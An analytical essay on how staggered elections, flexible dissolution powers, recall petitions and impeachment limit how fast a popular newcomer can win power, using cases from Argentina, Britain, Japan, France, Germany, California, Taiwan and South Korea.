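Argentina has a directly elected president and staggers elections to both chambers of its Congress. Voters choose about half of the 257 deputies every two years. A party that won all 130 seats due for election in 2027 would hold one more than the 129 needed for a majority. In the Senate, eight of the 24 districts (the 23 provinces and the city of Buenos Aires) elect three senators each every two years, two from the leading party and one from the runner-up. A new party that came first everywhere would hold 16 of the 72 seats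 after its first election, 32 after its second and 48 after its third. It would therefore pass the 37 needed for a majority only at the third election, four years after the first.

Javier Milei won Argentina's presidency in November 2023 as the leader of a party founded two years earlier. When he took office, his party had about 15 per cent of the deputies and a tenth of the senators, so he had to bargain with other parties to pass laws. Staggered legislative elections can keep a new party from gaining a majority even when it wins the presidency.

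### Members who are not facing election

Members who are not up for election may still respond to public opinion before their own turn comes, an effect that counting seats misses. Willumsen and Götz (2019), in *How does staggered membership renewal affect parliamentary behaviour?*, report that earlier comparative research found that an approaching election affects all the members of a chamber, including those who do not face election for another few years.

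A study of the French Senate found that as an election approached, senators who had to stand again became less active in parliament, while those who did not became more active. The study attributes this to the way France elects its senators. *The Effects of Election Proximity on Participatory Shirking* reports that members of Japan's upper house who faced election attended less often than their colleagues but spoke for longer when they took part.

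If a new party won every seat in one class, senators up for election two years later might start voting with it or even join it, which could give it a working majority before its second election. The French and Japanese studies offer only weak support for this because they measured attendance and activity, and a senator who works harder before an election is not necessarily moving toward the leading party.

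### Evidence from company boards

Company takeovers provide something close to a clean test of staggered elections, which no democracy has run. Many American companies divide their directors into three classes and let shareholders elect one class a year. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied hostile bids for such companies, which are takeover attempts that the directors oppose.

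The directors' main defense against a takeover is the "poison pill", which lets every other shareholder buy stock cheaply if the bidder acquires more than a set share of the company. This makes a takeover ruinously expensive. Only the board can cancel the pill, so the bidder must replace a majority of the directors. If the board is staggered and shareholders can neither remove directors early nor add new seats, the bidder has to win at two annual meetings. Bebchuk and colleagues call this an effective staggered board. They calculate that the bidder would wait one to two years, compared with zero to three years if shareholders elected the whole board every third year. The average wait is 18 months in both cases, but only the staggered board guarantees a wait of at least a year.

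Bidders also have to win twice. Shareholders are reluctant to give a bidder a third of the board without a firm offer, and the bidder must then keep that offer open for a year. In one of the paper's examples, a company is worth $100 today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, and the bidder could make it worth 20 per cent more in either case. An offer of $110 would win a vote today. A year later, shareholders will accept it only if the company is worth $70, and the bidder will then have to pay $110 for a company that is worth $84 to it.

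The study covers 92 hostile bids between 1996 and 2000. No bidder won control of an effective staggered board through the ballot, and only one contest reached a first vote. In that case, U.S. Surgical won two seats on the board of Circon, a medical device company, in October 1997. U.S. Surgical dropped its bid the following year after selling itself to a company that did not make hostile acquisitions. Nine months after the bid, 27 of the 45 companies with effective staggered boards (60 per cent) were still independent, compared with 16 of the other 47 (34 per cent). After adjusting for other differences between the bids, the estimates were 61 and 34 per cent. Since almost no one reached a vote, these results reflect bidders giving up or settling, and are little evidence of whether shareholders change their minds between two elections.

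Another eleven companies in the sample had staggered boards that a bidder could dismantle by removing directors or creating new seats, and those boards gave no measurable protection.

Protection from takeovers can also keep poor managers in place. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2011) examines two Delaware court rulings issued a few weeks apart. The first allowed shareholders to bring the annual meeting forward to January, which shortened the wait between the two elections a bidder had to win. The second overturned it. The affected companies appear to have gained value after the first ruling and lost value after the second, which is consistent with investors thinking the delay was costing them money.

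An established government resembles Circon's directors in some ways. It keeps its majority after losing the first election, and has every reason to hold on in the hope that something changes before the second. But a party that wants to govern the United States can't choose another country the way a frustrated bidder can choose another company. The party also doesn't have to hold a fixed-price offer open for a year, although it must keep its voters' support. And winning a third of the seats gives more power in the Senate than on a board, where the majority can keep the poison pill. The gap between 61 and 34 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often staggering would stop a political newcomer. The finding about staggered boards that bidders could dismantle applies more directly, because a staggered legislature or court also gives little protection if the winner of one election can rewrite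 the rules.

### Courts and central banks

Some public bodies take much longer to change than any elected chamber. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a board of seven governors with fourteen-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president who took office in January 2029 and filled only the scheduled vacancies would appoint governors in 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036. The fourth appointment, which completes a majority, would come seven years after the inauguration, in the last year of a second term. Governors often leave early, so the wait is usually shorter.

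Supreme Court justices have no fixed terms. Seats open when a justice dies or retires, and the Senate must approve each replacement. News From The States' *Democrats score control of US Senate in stunning midterm victory* (2026) notes that the new Democratic majority can block Trump's nominees to the courts, including the Supreme Court. A newcomer that had won the presidency but not the Senate could therefore be unable to fill even an open seat.

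The Court's protection is easier to remove than the Senate's, because the Constitution establishes the Senate's three classes, while Congress sets the number of justices by ordinary law. A party that controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency could add seats to the Court and fill them at once, much as a bidder can add seats to a poorly protected corporate board. A newcomer needs two elections to win the Senate, and that delay also helps protect the Court.

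## Early elections and who can call them

Elections for Congress and the presidency fall on known dates, but most parliamentary democracies fix only the latest date for the next election. In post-war Europe, 42 per cent of elections came before the parliament's maximum term ended, according to Schleiter. A newcomer in such a country may face an election within weeks or have to wait the whole term, and the people it hopes to replace often decide when the election is held.

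### Who can dissolve a legislature

The power to dissolve a legislature may belong to a president, a prime minister, the legislature itself, or several of them together, and most constitutions require an election within a set time afterwards. *Dissolution of Parliament* (Bulmer, 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions, describes the main arrangements.

In many countries with a British constitutional tradition, the head of state signs the order dissolving parliament but normally has to follow the prime minister's advice. In Ireland, the president may refuse a request from a prime minister who has lost the support of the lower house. The French president has to consult the prime minister and the heads of both chambers but doesn't need their agreement. Parliaments in Lithuania and Kosovo can dissolve themselves, but only if three-fifths of all members vote for it in Lithuania, or two-thirds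 in Kosovo, which will often give the larger opposition parties a veto.

Where a constitution allows parliament to be dissolved early only in a deadlock, the president may be required to dissolve it. Fiji's president, for example, must do so after three failed votes on a prime minister. A new party with no seats cannot cause such a deadlock, but a party with enough seats to block every possible government could use these rules to force another election.

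Portugal's president cannot dissolve parliament for six months after an election, so a president who dislikes the result cannot immediately call another. Several countries forbid dissolution during a war or state of emergency, when the authorities may also be able to postpone elections.

Australia can suspend the staggered terms of its Senate. If the Senate and the lower house reach a serious deadlock over a bill, the prime minister can ask the governor-general to dissolve both at once, which is called a "double dissolution". All 76 senators then face the voters together, as they did in 2016, and a new party could win a Senate majority in one election instead of two. But only the government can ask for a double dissolution, and it has little reason to do so while a new party is ahead.

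People outside government and parliament seldom have a formal role in calling early elections. Latvia is unusual in letting a tenth of its voters propose a referendum on dissolving parliament.

### Scoring the power to dissolve

Goplerud and Schleiter, in *An Index of Assembly Dissolution Powers*, put numbers on these rules for 39 parliamentary democracies since 1945. Each actor in each country gets a score from 0, for no power to bring about an early election, to 10, for a single person who can call one at will. The score starts at 10 and shrinks with every obstacle:

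score = 10 × role × trigger × collective action × time barriers × consent

| Factor | How the multiplier works |
|---|---|
| Role | 1 for an actor who can raise the question directly; 0.5 for a legislature that can do so only through ordinary politics, such as rejecting a budget; 0.25 if it takes a crisis, such as repeated failure to form a government |
| Trigger | For an actor who can act only after someone else: 0.5 if the other actor is free to start the process, or the other actor's own lower multiplier if not |
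| Collective action | 1 for one person; 0.85 for a cabinet; 0.70 for a simple majority of the legislature; 0.55 for an absolute majority; 0.40 for two-thirds |
| Time barriers | 1, minus 0.1 for each year in which the constitution rules out dissolution |
| Consent | 0.5 for each other actor who must agree; 0.95 for each one who must merely be consulted |

Actors with several routes to an early election get small bonuses. If the routes produce different scores, the index keeps the highest.

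The German chancellor can start the process of calling an early election by asking the Bundestag, the lower house, for a vote of confidence. The chancellor can do this alone and at any time, so the first four multipliers are all 1. An election follows only if the Bundestag votes the motion down and the president then agrees to dissolve it. Each of these consents halves the chancellor's score, giving 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The president scores 5 because the president decides alone, but only after the chancellor has lost a vote. The Bundestag scores 1.75.

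Multiplying makes sense because a single absolute obstacle should reduce the whole score to zero, which adding points would not do. The sizes of the penalties are still judgements, and one looks wrong. A three-fifths requirement has a multiplier of 0.25, which is harsher than the 0.40 for two-thirds, although three-fifths is easier to reach. Lithuania's parliament therefore probably deserves more than its score of 2.5.

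On an index of the power to dissolve parliament, the prime ministers of Denmark, Canada and Ireland score 10, and Romania's president scores about 2. Norway, which has fixed terms, has no scores. Cheibub and Rasch note in *Constitutional parliamentarism in Europe, 1800–2019* that only ten of the 56 constitutions in the index give anyone the full 10. Nineteenth-century monarchs used dissolution to get rid of hostile parliaments, whereas newer constitutions mostly reserve it for deadlocks. The share of European parliaments that served at least 90 per cent of their terms rose from about a tenth in the 1850s to nearly 60 per cent by 2019.

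### The average wait when terms vary

The average wait of T/2 used for American offices applies only when every term has the same length. Schleiter reports that parliaments last 3.3 years on average under flexible terms and 3.8 years under semi-fixed ones. Because flexible terms vary in length, the average wait under them is more than 1.65 years, half the average term.

A random moment is more likely to fall in a long parliament than in a short one, so when parliaments vary in length, the average wait for the next election is more than half the average length. Suppose a country alternates between parliaments of one year and five years. The average length is three years, and half of that is 1.5 years. But five of every six years fall in a long parliament, where the average wait is 2.5 years, and one falls in a short parliament, where it is half a year. The overall average wait is therefore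 5/6 × 2.5 + 1/6 × 0.5, or about 2.2 years.

The same weighting works for any mixture of lengths. A parliament of length T catches a random moment with a probability proportional to T, and the average wait inside it is T/2. Multiplying the two and averaging over all parliaments gives:

average wait for the next election = E[T²] / (2 × E[T])

Here E[T] is the average length and E[T²] is the average of the squared lengths. E[T²] equals the square of the average length plus the square of the standard deviation. Schleiter gives no standard deviation, so this example assumes 1.2 years. Then E[T²] is 3.3² + 1.2² = 12.33, and dividing by 6.6 gives about 1.9 years. The variation in length adds eleven weeks to the simple estimate.

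In Norway, where every parliament lasts exactly four years, a newcomer waits 2.0 years on average. On these figures, flexible terms shorten that wait by less than two months, and with a spread of 1.5 years they would hardly shorten it at all. Under semi-fixed terms, with an average length of 3.8 years and a spread of 1.2 years, the average wait is 2.1 years.

Entry deadlines and transfer periods add to the wait, but they are usually short where an election can be called suddenly. Under British rules they add about a month, so a newcomer would wait about 23 months on average for the chance to govern. That is close to the 22 months for a seat in the US House of Representatives and well below the 37.5 months for the presidency.

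### Who gains from choosing the date

The calculation assumes that election dates don't depend on the newcomer's popularity, but a government that can choose the date will usually avoid one that suits its rivals.

In *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, Schleiter and Tavits sorted 318 elections in 27 European countries between 1945 and 2013 by cause. They classed 186 as regular and 88 as the result of a government failing, for example by losing a coalition partner or its majority. Governments called the other 44 early to exploit their own popularity or their opponents' weakness. After these opportunistic elections, 75 per cent of prime ministers kept their posts, compared with 49 per cent after regular ones, and their parties' vote share was about 8 percentage points higher.

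Part of that gap could reflect the kind of government that calls an early election. To isolate the effect of timing, Schleiter and Tavits compared governments according to how much legal power their prime ministers had to dissolve parliament. Most of these powers date from a country's founding or a past crisis, so today's government did not choose them to suit its own prospects. If the powers affect votes only by making opportunistic elections more likely, the comparison shows how much vote share governments gain by choosing the date. The estimated gain is about 5 percentage points, but a little over 2 when the comparison covers only Western Europe.

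Calling an early election may not benefit a government. The political scientist Alastair Smith argued that voters take a surprise election as a sign that the government expects bad news, and some Canadians resented the early election that Prime Minister Jean Chrétien called in 2000. The European results suggest that governments usually gain more from calling early elections than they lose from such reactions. Governments also misjudge public opinion, and one that loses an early election gives up the rest of its term.

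An outsider's popularity can therefore delay the next election. In the flexible example, at a random moment, the last election was on average about 1.9 years ago and the next is on average about 1.9 years away. If the government reacts to a popular outsider by serving out a five-year maximum, the outsider waits 3.1 years on average instead of 1.9. With a four-year maximum, the average wait is 2.1 years. Governments can't always hold on that long, since early elections in the European data followed a government's failure twice as often as its opportunism. But an outsider's lead in the polls also gives small coalition partners and nervous members of parliament a reason to keep a weak government in office.

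A government may also call an election before a new rival is ready. Chrétien did so in 2000, while the main opposition party, the newly reorganised Canadian Alliance, was still unprepared, and he kept his majority. Flexible terms can mean that a new party faces an election too early to win and then waits years for the next one.

### Britain's fixed-term law and its repeal

Britain changed its dissolution rules twice in eleven years, so its recent history shows how much such rules restrain a government. Before 2011, a prime minister could ask the monarch for an election at any time. Schleiter counts 10 of the 17 post-war elections under this system as early elections that prime ministers timed for their own advantage.

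A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats passed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act in September 2011, saying it would bring stability and prevent the manipulation of election dates. The act set elections for every fifth May. An earlier election could take place only if two-thirds of all MPs (434) voted for one, or if a simple majority passed a vote of no confidence and the Commons then failed to back a government within 14 days. On the Goplerud and Schleiter index, the prime minister's score fell from 10 to zero, while Parliament gained a score of 4.

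In April 2017 the Conservative prime minister, Theresa May, was about 20 points ahead in the polls and wanted an election three years before it was due. Labour could have blocked it by abstaining, because the motion needed the votes of two-thirds of MPs. May would then have had to ask her own MPs to vote that they had no confidence in her, which would have drawn attention to her motives. But an opposition that refuses an election looks afraid of the voters, and Labour voted for it. The motion passed easily, and May lost her majority in June.

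Boris Johnson found it harder to call an early election in 2019, when he led a minority government during the dispute over leaving the European Union. The Politics Teacher, a British teaching website, notes that his government failed three times that year to get the required two-thirds majority. Opposition parties wanted to rule out leaving without an agreement before they would accept an election. After the third defeat, on 28 October, the government introduced a short bill that set polling day for 12 December regardless of the 2011 Act. Like any ordinary bill, it needed only a simple majority of those voting. Enough opposition MPs were now willing to support it, and it became law within three days.

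The 2011 Act therefore delayed Johnson by about eight weeks, since he had first wanted the election on 15 October, and it did so only because he had no majority in the Commons. A government with a secure majority could have passed the same short bill at the start. The index does not capture this weakness because it scores the rules as written. Goplerud and Schleiter justify this on the grounds that most constitutions are hard to change, but they name Britain, New Zealand and Israel as exceptions.

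Parliament repealed the 2011 Act on 24 March 2022 through the *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022*. According to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2022), the monarch can again dissolve Parliament at the prime minister's request, as if the 2011 Act had never existed. Otherwise, Parliament dissolves automatically five years after it first meets. Strong (2022) argued in *The intention behind the repeal of the Fixed-term Parliaments Act* that the repeal was meant to strengthen the government and the Conservative Party.

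The Conservatives gained little from the power to choose the election date. SPICe Spotlight (2024), the Scottish Parliament's research blog, reports that Rishi Sunak asked for a dissolution on 30 May 2024 and that an early election followed on 4 July. Sunak could have waited until January 2025. His party was far behind in the polls and lost heavily, and the power to choose the next date passed to Labour.

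Since then, British politics has shown how little flexible terms may do for a popular newcomer. Reform UK, a right-wing party with only five MPs after the 2024 election, led Labour in the polls for almost 18 months, but Labour changed its leader rather than call an election. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised before taking office not to hold an early election, according to Euronews' *Prospective UK PM Burnham rules out early general election* (2026). By September 2026 Labour led the polls again. Some in the party wanted to use the lead to keep Reform out of power for another five years, Dunn (2026) reports in *Is Burnham right to rule out an early election?*, but a new projection gave Labour only 250 seats in a parliament with no majority. Burnham again refused, saying the next general election would not be until 2029, as Lynch, Meakin-Durrant and Lithgow (2026) report in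 *Burnham rules out early general election amid polling lead for Labour*.

### How fast an early election can come

An early election can take place soon after someone with the power to call it decides to do so. The times in the table run from the day the early election became public or, in Germany, from the day the coalition collapsed.

| Election | Starting date | Days until entry deadline | Days until the vote | How much earlier than the regular election |
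|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, July 2024 | 22 May 2024 | 16 | 43 | Up to 7 months |
| France, June–July 2024 | 9 June 2024 | 7 | 28 (second round) | About 3 years |
| Germany, February 2025 | 6 November 2024 | 75 | 109 | 7 months |
| Japan, February 2026 | 19 January 2026 | 8 | 20 | More than 2½ years |

Short entry deadlines are a serious obstacle to a party that does not yet exist. A week is enough for an established party to submit its candidate list, but a new party would have to find hundreds of people willing to stand in that time. In a country with flexible terms, a newcomer must always be ready because it cannot know when the deadline will fall.

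#### Germany, 2024–25

Germany's process was the slowest because several people had to act in turn. On 6 November 2024 the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, dismissed his finance minister, and their three-party coalition broke up. Scholz first planned to hold a confidence vote in January and an election by the end of March. The opposition, which was well ahead in the polls, pressed him to move faster. On 16 December he called a confidence vote that he intended to lose, and he lost it by 394 to 207, with 116 abstentions. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier dissolved the Bundestag on 27 December, and the country voted on 23 February 2025.

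A chancellor with a score of only 2.5 thus got an election within four months because the others whose consent he needed also wanted one. The consent requirement would have been a much stronger safeguard if a popular chancellor had sought an election at a bad time for the opposition. Scholz stayed on as caretaker until 6 May, when the Bundestag elected Friedrich Merz to replace him, six months after the coalition collapsed.

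#### France, 2024

Emmanuel Macron needed no one's consent to dissolve France's National Assembly on 9 June 2024, hours after the National Rally, a far-right party, won the country's election to the European Parliament by a wide margin. This gave the National Rally a chance to win a majority three years ahead of schedule. The party led the first round on 30 June. Before the second round a week later, many left-wing and centrist candidates withdrew in each other's favour, and the National Rally finished third in seats. Macron's own alliance lost about a third of its seats, and no group had a majority.

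Bulmer notes that a president takes a smaller personal risk than a prime minister in calling such an election, because the president's own post is not at stake. Partly for this reason, the French constitution forbids another dissolution for a year after an early election, so France in effect had a fixed-term parliament until July 2025. When the Assembly brought down Michel Barnier's government in December 2024, Macron could not call another election and had to find a new prime minister whom the same Assembly would tolerate. Anyone who became popular in August 2024 had to wait at least eleven months for a chance to win the Assembly, however badly the government was doing.

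Macron scores 9.03 on the index, losing points only for the two consultations. Goplerud and Schleiter leave out special rules for legislatures elected early, so the score does not reflect the bar on dissolving such a legislature again too soon. Anyone making an estimate for France therefore has to check the date of the last dissolution as well as the score.

#### Japan, 2026

Sanae Takaichi became Japan's prime minister in October 2025, between general elections, and led a coalition one seat short of a majority in the lower house. Her approval rating was between 60 and 70 per cent, far above her party's. Pietrewicz's *The LDP Achieves a Historic Victory in Japan's General Election* (2026) explains that she wanted to turn this popularity into seats for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). On 19 January 2026 she announced that she would dissolve the house four days later, saying it was time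 for the people to decide whether she should be prime minister (Asia News Network, *Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to dissolve Lower House for Feb. 8*, 2026).

The vote on 8 February came 16 days after the dissolution, the shortest interval since the Second World War, according to Jiji Press, in *Japan's Lower House Dissolved for Feb. 8 Election*. The LDP rose from 198 seats to 316 of the 465. Its main opponent, a recently formed alliance of two parties, lost 123 seats and kept 49. The Blavatnik School of Government's *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics* notes that the short campaign made substantive debate difficult and that attention, especially on social media, focused on Takaichi.

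The result also made the staggered upper house less of an obstacle. The coalition still has no majority there, but the LDP now holds more than two-thirds of the lower house and can override the upper house's rejection of a bill. Amending the constitution is harder because it requires two-thirds of each house and a referendum.

Japan's election shows how flexible terms could help a head of government who gained a clear advantage in AI. If AI persuasion worked within weeks, such a leader could call an election before rivals caught up or voters had second thoughts. Winning would usually also bring a new full term. Takaichi's new majority can last until February 2030, whereas the old house's term would have ended in October 2028. Sweden removes this reward because the winner of an early election serves only until the next scheduled one.

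## Recall votes and removal from office

Governments, presidents and legislatures usually decide when to hold early elections, but voters can start a recall by signing a petition. Recall is of limited use to a popular outsider who wants to avoid waiting for the next scheduled election, because voters in most countries cannot recall their national leaders, and the recalls that have reached a vote took many months.

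### Where voters can start a recall

Americans cannot recall a president or a member of Congress. Only a two-thirds vote of the House or Senate can expel a member, according to the California Secretary of State's *Procedures for Recalling State and Local Officials* (2024). Recall therefore does not shorten a newcomer's wait for federal office.

The Venice Commission's *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* lists Bolivia, Ecuador, Venezuela and Taiwan as places outside Europe where voters can recall all elected authorities. It lists eight other countries, including Nigeria, Uganda and Panama, where voters can recall members of parliament. This slightly overstates the recall power in Taiwan, where legislators elected from party lists are exempt and only the legislature can propose recalling the president.

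Under Britain's Recall of MPs Act 2015, voters can petition to recall an MP only if the MP has been sentenced to prison, convicted of making false expenses claims, or suspended from the House of Commons for at least ten sitting days. If a tenth of the constituency's voters sign within six weeks, the MP loses the seat but may stand in the by-election that follows. Unpopularity is not a ground for recall, so even a party that could collect the signatures quickly has to wait until an MP's misconduct meets one of these conditions.

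### How a California recall works

Many recall laws protect officials from recall at the start of a term, which stops the losers of an election from immediately demanding another vote. Taiwan protects its legislators for the first year, and Mexico protects its president for the first half of a six-year term. California protects local officials for the first 90 days but does not protect its governor.

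To recall a California governor, at least 50 voters must sign and publish a notice giving their reasons. The governor has seven days to reply, and the secretary of state then checks the wording of the petition. Once the secretary approves it, organisers have 160 days to collect signatures equal to 12 per cent of the votes cast at the last election for governor.

The table shows the time limits in the secretary of state's guide, counted from approval of the petition, with business days converted to approximate calendar days.

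| Stage | Shortest (days) | Longest (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers collect signatures | 0 | 160 |
| Counties check them | 0 | 84 |
| Signers may withdraw, and counties report withdrawals | 42 | 58 |
| State officials estimate the cost | 0 | 42 |
| A legislative committee reviews the estimate | 0 | 30 |
| The state prepares for the vote | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 102 | 454 |

Even if organisers collected every signature overnight and officials finished their work at once, Californians would wait more than three months to vote on a recall. The longest wait is about 15 months, and the state can delay the vote by up to 100 more days to combine it with a regular election.

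### California in 2003

Gray Davis, a Democrat, won a second term as governor in November 2002. Two groups of opponents announced recall campaigns on 5 February 2003, and the secretary of state approved a petition on 25 March. It needed 897,158 signatures. The drive went slowly until Darrell Issa, a wealthy Republican congressman, began paying people to collect signatures, as the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. By mid-July the organizers had 1.7 million.

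The secretary of state certified the petition on 23 July, and the lieutenant governor set the vote for 7 October. The law at the time had no periods for withdrawing signatures or estimating costs, so the legal minimum between approval of the petition and the vote was 60 days, but it took 196. Voters removed Davis and, on the same ballot, chose the actor Arnold Schwarzenegger to serve the rest of the term. Officials certified the result on 14 November, and Schwarzenegger took office three days later (VOA's *Schwarzenegger Sworn In as California Governor* (2003)). The process took 237 days from approval of the petition, or almost eight months.

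Schwarzenegger's own wait was much shorter. According to NNBW's *Key dates in the California recall election*, he announced his candidacy on 6 August, three days before the deadline, after other people had collected the recall signatures. Candidates needed only 65 signatures and $3,500 to enter. The entry deadline was 59 days before the vote and the winner took office 41 days after it, so a newcomer could go from candidate to governor in 100 days.

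### The failed attempt of 2021

Governor Gavin Newsom's opponents needed 1,495,709 signatures to put his recall on the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Gavin Newsom recall, Governor of California (2019-2021)/Path to the ballot*. They collected 1,719,900 valid signatures after a judge gave them extra time. Ballot Access News noted that the petition would have failed without the extension.

By late April 2021, the organisers of the recall against California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had enough signatures to force a vote. Signers could withdraw their names between 26 April and 8 June. If every later stage had taken its full time, the state would not have certified the recall until 27 September, according to SCOCAblog's *Two state officials will shape the recall election*, and the vote would have come in late November or December. But the Legislature, controlled by Newsom's fellow Democrats,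 provided $35 million for the election and let the secretary of state skip the rest of the budget review. The secretary certified the petition on 1 July, and Californians voted on 14 September. The governor's allies therefore had more control over the date of the vote than the recall's organisers did.

Newsom won with 62 per cent of the vote. *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the election cost taxpayers about $200 million. The two campaigns spent another $100 million.

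If voters had removed Newsom, the replacement candidate with the most votes could have become governor with very little support. Only about 28 per cent of those who took part in the recall chose the leading candidate. Partly for this reason, Democratic lawmakers proposed separating removal from the choice of a successor. Voters appear to have approved the change, Proposition 5, last month, by about 52 per cent to 48 with most votes counted. Officials have until 11 December to certify the result (CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026)).

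Under California's new rules, the lieutenant governor takes over from a recalled governor. The California Secretary of State's *Changes Recall Election Process for Statewide Officers* explains that voters elect a new governor before the regular date only if the recall comes early enough in the first two years of the term. The governor elected last month takes office in January 2027, so a newcomer who led a successful recall would probably have to wait until the November 2028 election to run for the office. If the recall came too late for that election, the lieutenant governor would serve until January 2031.

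Proposition 5 thus prevents a candidate from becoming governor the way Schwarzenegger did. But anyone who has already won over the lieutenant governor could still make that ally governor through a successful recall, without another election.

### Taiwan in 2025

Taiwan's 2025 recall votes could have changed which parties controlled the legislature. In 2024 voters had elected a president from the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) but given the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and its allies a legislative majority. That majority cut the budget and passed rules that left the Constitutional Court without enough judges to decide cases. Civic groups responded by trying to recall the KMT's district legislators.

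In Taiwan, organisers can begin a recall after a legislator's first year in office by submitting the signatures of 1 per cent of the district's voters (Tedards, 2025, *Taiwan's 2025 Recalls*). They then have 60 days to collect signatures from 10 per cent. The vote takes place 20 to 60 days after the election commission certifies the petition. To remove the legislator, yes votes must outnumber no votes and equal at least a quarter of all registered voters, a condition that the Central Election Commission's *Introduction of Recall* also gives. A by-election follows within three months, and the recalled legislator cannot stand in it.

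Organisers cannot file a petition during the protected year, but they can prepare one. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2020) quotes the commission's view that the law sets no other limit on timing, and argues that organisers may therefore collect the first signatures during that year. In 2025, 19 groups filed their first petitions on the first working day after the year ended.

Another 16 groups filed before stricter rules took effect later that month. The KMT and its allies had passed a law requiring organisers and signers to provide copies of their identity cards (Taipei Times, 2025), so legislators facing recall had helped make later petitions harder to complete.

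Of the 35 petitions that passed the first stage, 31 gathered enough signatures to force a vote. The DPP held 51 of the 113 seats and would have needed to gain six for a majority. But if voters had removed 12 KMT legislators, DW noted, the DPP would have had a temporary majority of the 101 remaining members until by-elections filled the empty seats.

Voters removed none of the 31 legislators, so getting a tenth of a district to sign a petition was a poor guide to what the majority wanted. On 26 July all 24 legislators facing a vote survived, along with the mayor of Hsinchu. In seven of those 25 contests the yes votes reached a quarter of the electorate, but the no votes outnumbered them (Focus Taiwan (2025)). On 23 August the remaining seven legislators won between 64 and 69 per cent of the vote, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

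### Recalls of presidents

Welp and Whitehead's *Referendums about Presidential Mandates* gives the fullest count of attempts to recall presidents, covering Latin America from 1990 to 2022. It lists six attempts, of which two reached a vote and none removed a president.

Electoral authorities stopped the other four attempts. Ecuador's authority twice refused to let organisers start collecting signatures against Rafael Correa. Venezuela's authority, which Welp and Whitehead describe as "co-opted", blocked recalls of Nicolás Maduro in 2016 and 2022. A recall law is of little use to challengers if the president controls the officials who approve petitions.

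In August 2004, Venezuela voted on whether to recall President Hugo Chávez. He won with 59 per cent of the vote, although opposition leaders disputed the result. Repeated delays had given the government time to launch popular social programmes, and Caracas Chronicles' *The Sloppy History of the Recall Referendum in Venezuela* (2022) describes these as a plausible reason for his victory.

In Mexico's 2022 recall, supporters of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador organised the petition to demonstrate his popularity. Most opponents stayed at home. Turnout was below 18 per cent, far short of the 40 per cent needed for a valid removal, and more than nine in ten of those who voted wanted him to stay. If the recall had succeeded, Congress would have elected someone to finish the term, without a new popular election.

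Six attempts are too few to estimate how often a well-run recall would succeed, especially since officials blocked four of them. But Latin American governments often fall early in other ways. Welp and Whitehead count 21 governments that ended in political crises between 1985 and 2021, through resignations, impeachments and other forced departures.

### Impeachment followed by an election

Impeachment is a formal accusation of wrongdoing, usually by a legislature, that can lead to an official's removal. In many countries a vice-president finishes the term of a president who is removed, but South Korea elects a new president, as it did soon after removing Yoon Suk Yeol.

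On 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law, and the National Assembly voted within hours to end it. The first impeachment vote failed on 7 December because most of Yoon's party stayed away. A week later the Assembly impeached him with 204 of 300 votes, just over the required two-thirds. The opposition had only 192 seats, so at least 12 members of his own party must have voted with it.

Yoon lost the president's powers immediately, but the Constitutional Court still had to decide whether to remove him from office. It had up to 180 days and took 111. On 4 April 2025 it removed him unanimously, so the country had to hold an election within 60 days. Candidates had until 11 May to register. Lee Jae-myung won on 3 June and took office the next day, six months after Yoon declared martial law and about 21 months before the next regular election was due.

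The winner of an election held after a South Korean president is removed gets a full five-year term. A newcomer can enter the race until about three weeks before the vote and, after winning, takes office almost immediately. But a newcomer cannot trigger the election by becoming popular. The Assembly needs grounds for impeachment, and the court must find a serious breach of the law. In 2004 the court returned President Roh Moo-hyun to power two months after his impeachment because it did not consider his violations serious enough.

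### What persuasion could speed up

For three of these cases, the table separates the time taken to gather enough support to start the formal process from the time that followed.

| Case | Days to gather support | Further days until the vote | Days from vote to office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2003 | 120, including signature checks | 76 | 41 | 237 |
| Taiwan, July 2025 | 137, including signature checks | 36 | No one removed | 173 |
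| South Korea, 2024–25 | 11, from martial law to impeachment | 171 | 1 | 183 |

An AI-advantaged actor could save the most time on signatures. Money had already sped up the 2003 campaign, and better persuasion and organisation might speed up a campaign further. But in California each voter must sign by hand in front of a witness. If each collector gathered 100 valid signatures a day, a thousand collectors would need about 15 days to gather the 1.5 million required in 2021. Even if the signatures and checks in 2003 had taken only a day, Schwarzenegger would have taken office almost four months after the petition's approval.

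Persuading more voters does little to shorten the later stages of a recall or impeachment. California requires at least 60 days between certifying a recall petition and holding the vote, and people who signed the petition now get another six weeks to withdraw their signatures. In South Korea, public pressure may help bring about the impeachment vote that sends a case to the Constitutional Court, but the court can then take months to rule, however many people want the president gone.

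Courts can also speed up or delay a recall. In July 2003 a California court sided with organisers who wanted counties to check signatures faster. On 15 September federal judges halted the election because some counties still used unreliable punch-card ballots, and a larger panel reversed that decision eight days later. Legislatures can shorten the process too, as California's did in 2021. Whoever controls the legislature may therefore be able to remove some of the delays that protect a governor from recall.

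### Can a brief change of opinion undo an election?

Recall makes election results less final, because an official's opponents can ask voters to reverse their decision within months. Supporters of Proposition 5, including the League of Women Voters of California, argued that politicians were using recalls to redo elections they had lost and that recall should not be "a shortcut to power". Opponents of the proposition replied that California's system had worked for a century and that voters should be able to replace a failed official immediately.

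Tedards, writing shortly before Taiwan's votes, argued that the fear of rerun elections was probably exaggerated. A Taiwanese recall removes one person, and that person's party can win the seat back at the by-election. Voters also tend to resent people who question their earlier choice, so an unjustified recall may hurt its organisers. The results in Taiwan fit that argument, and California's record gives it some support. The state's official account of the 2003 recall lists 31 earlier attempts to recall governors, none of which reached a vote. Since 1913, only 11 recalls of state officials have qualified for the ballot, and six have succeeded.

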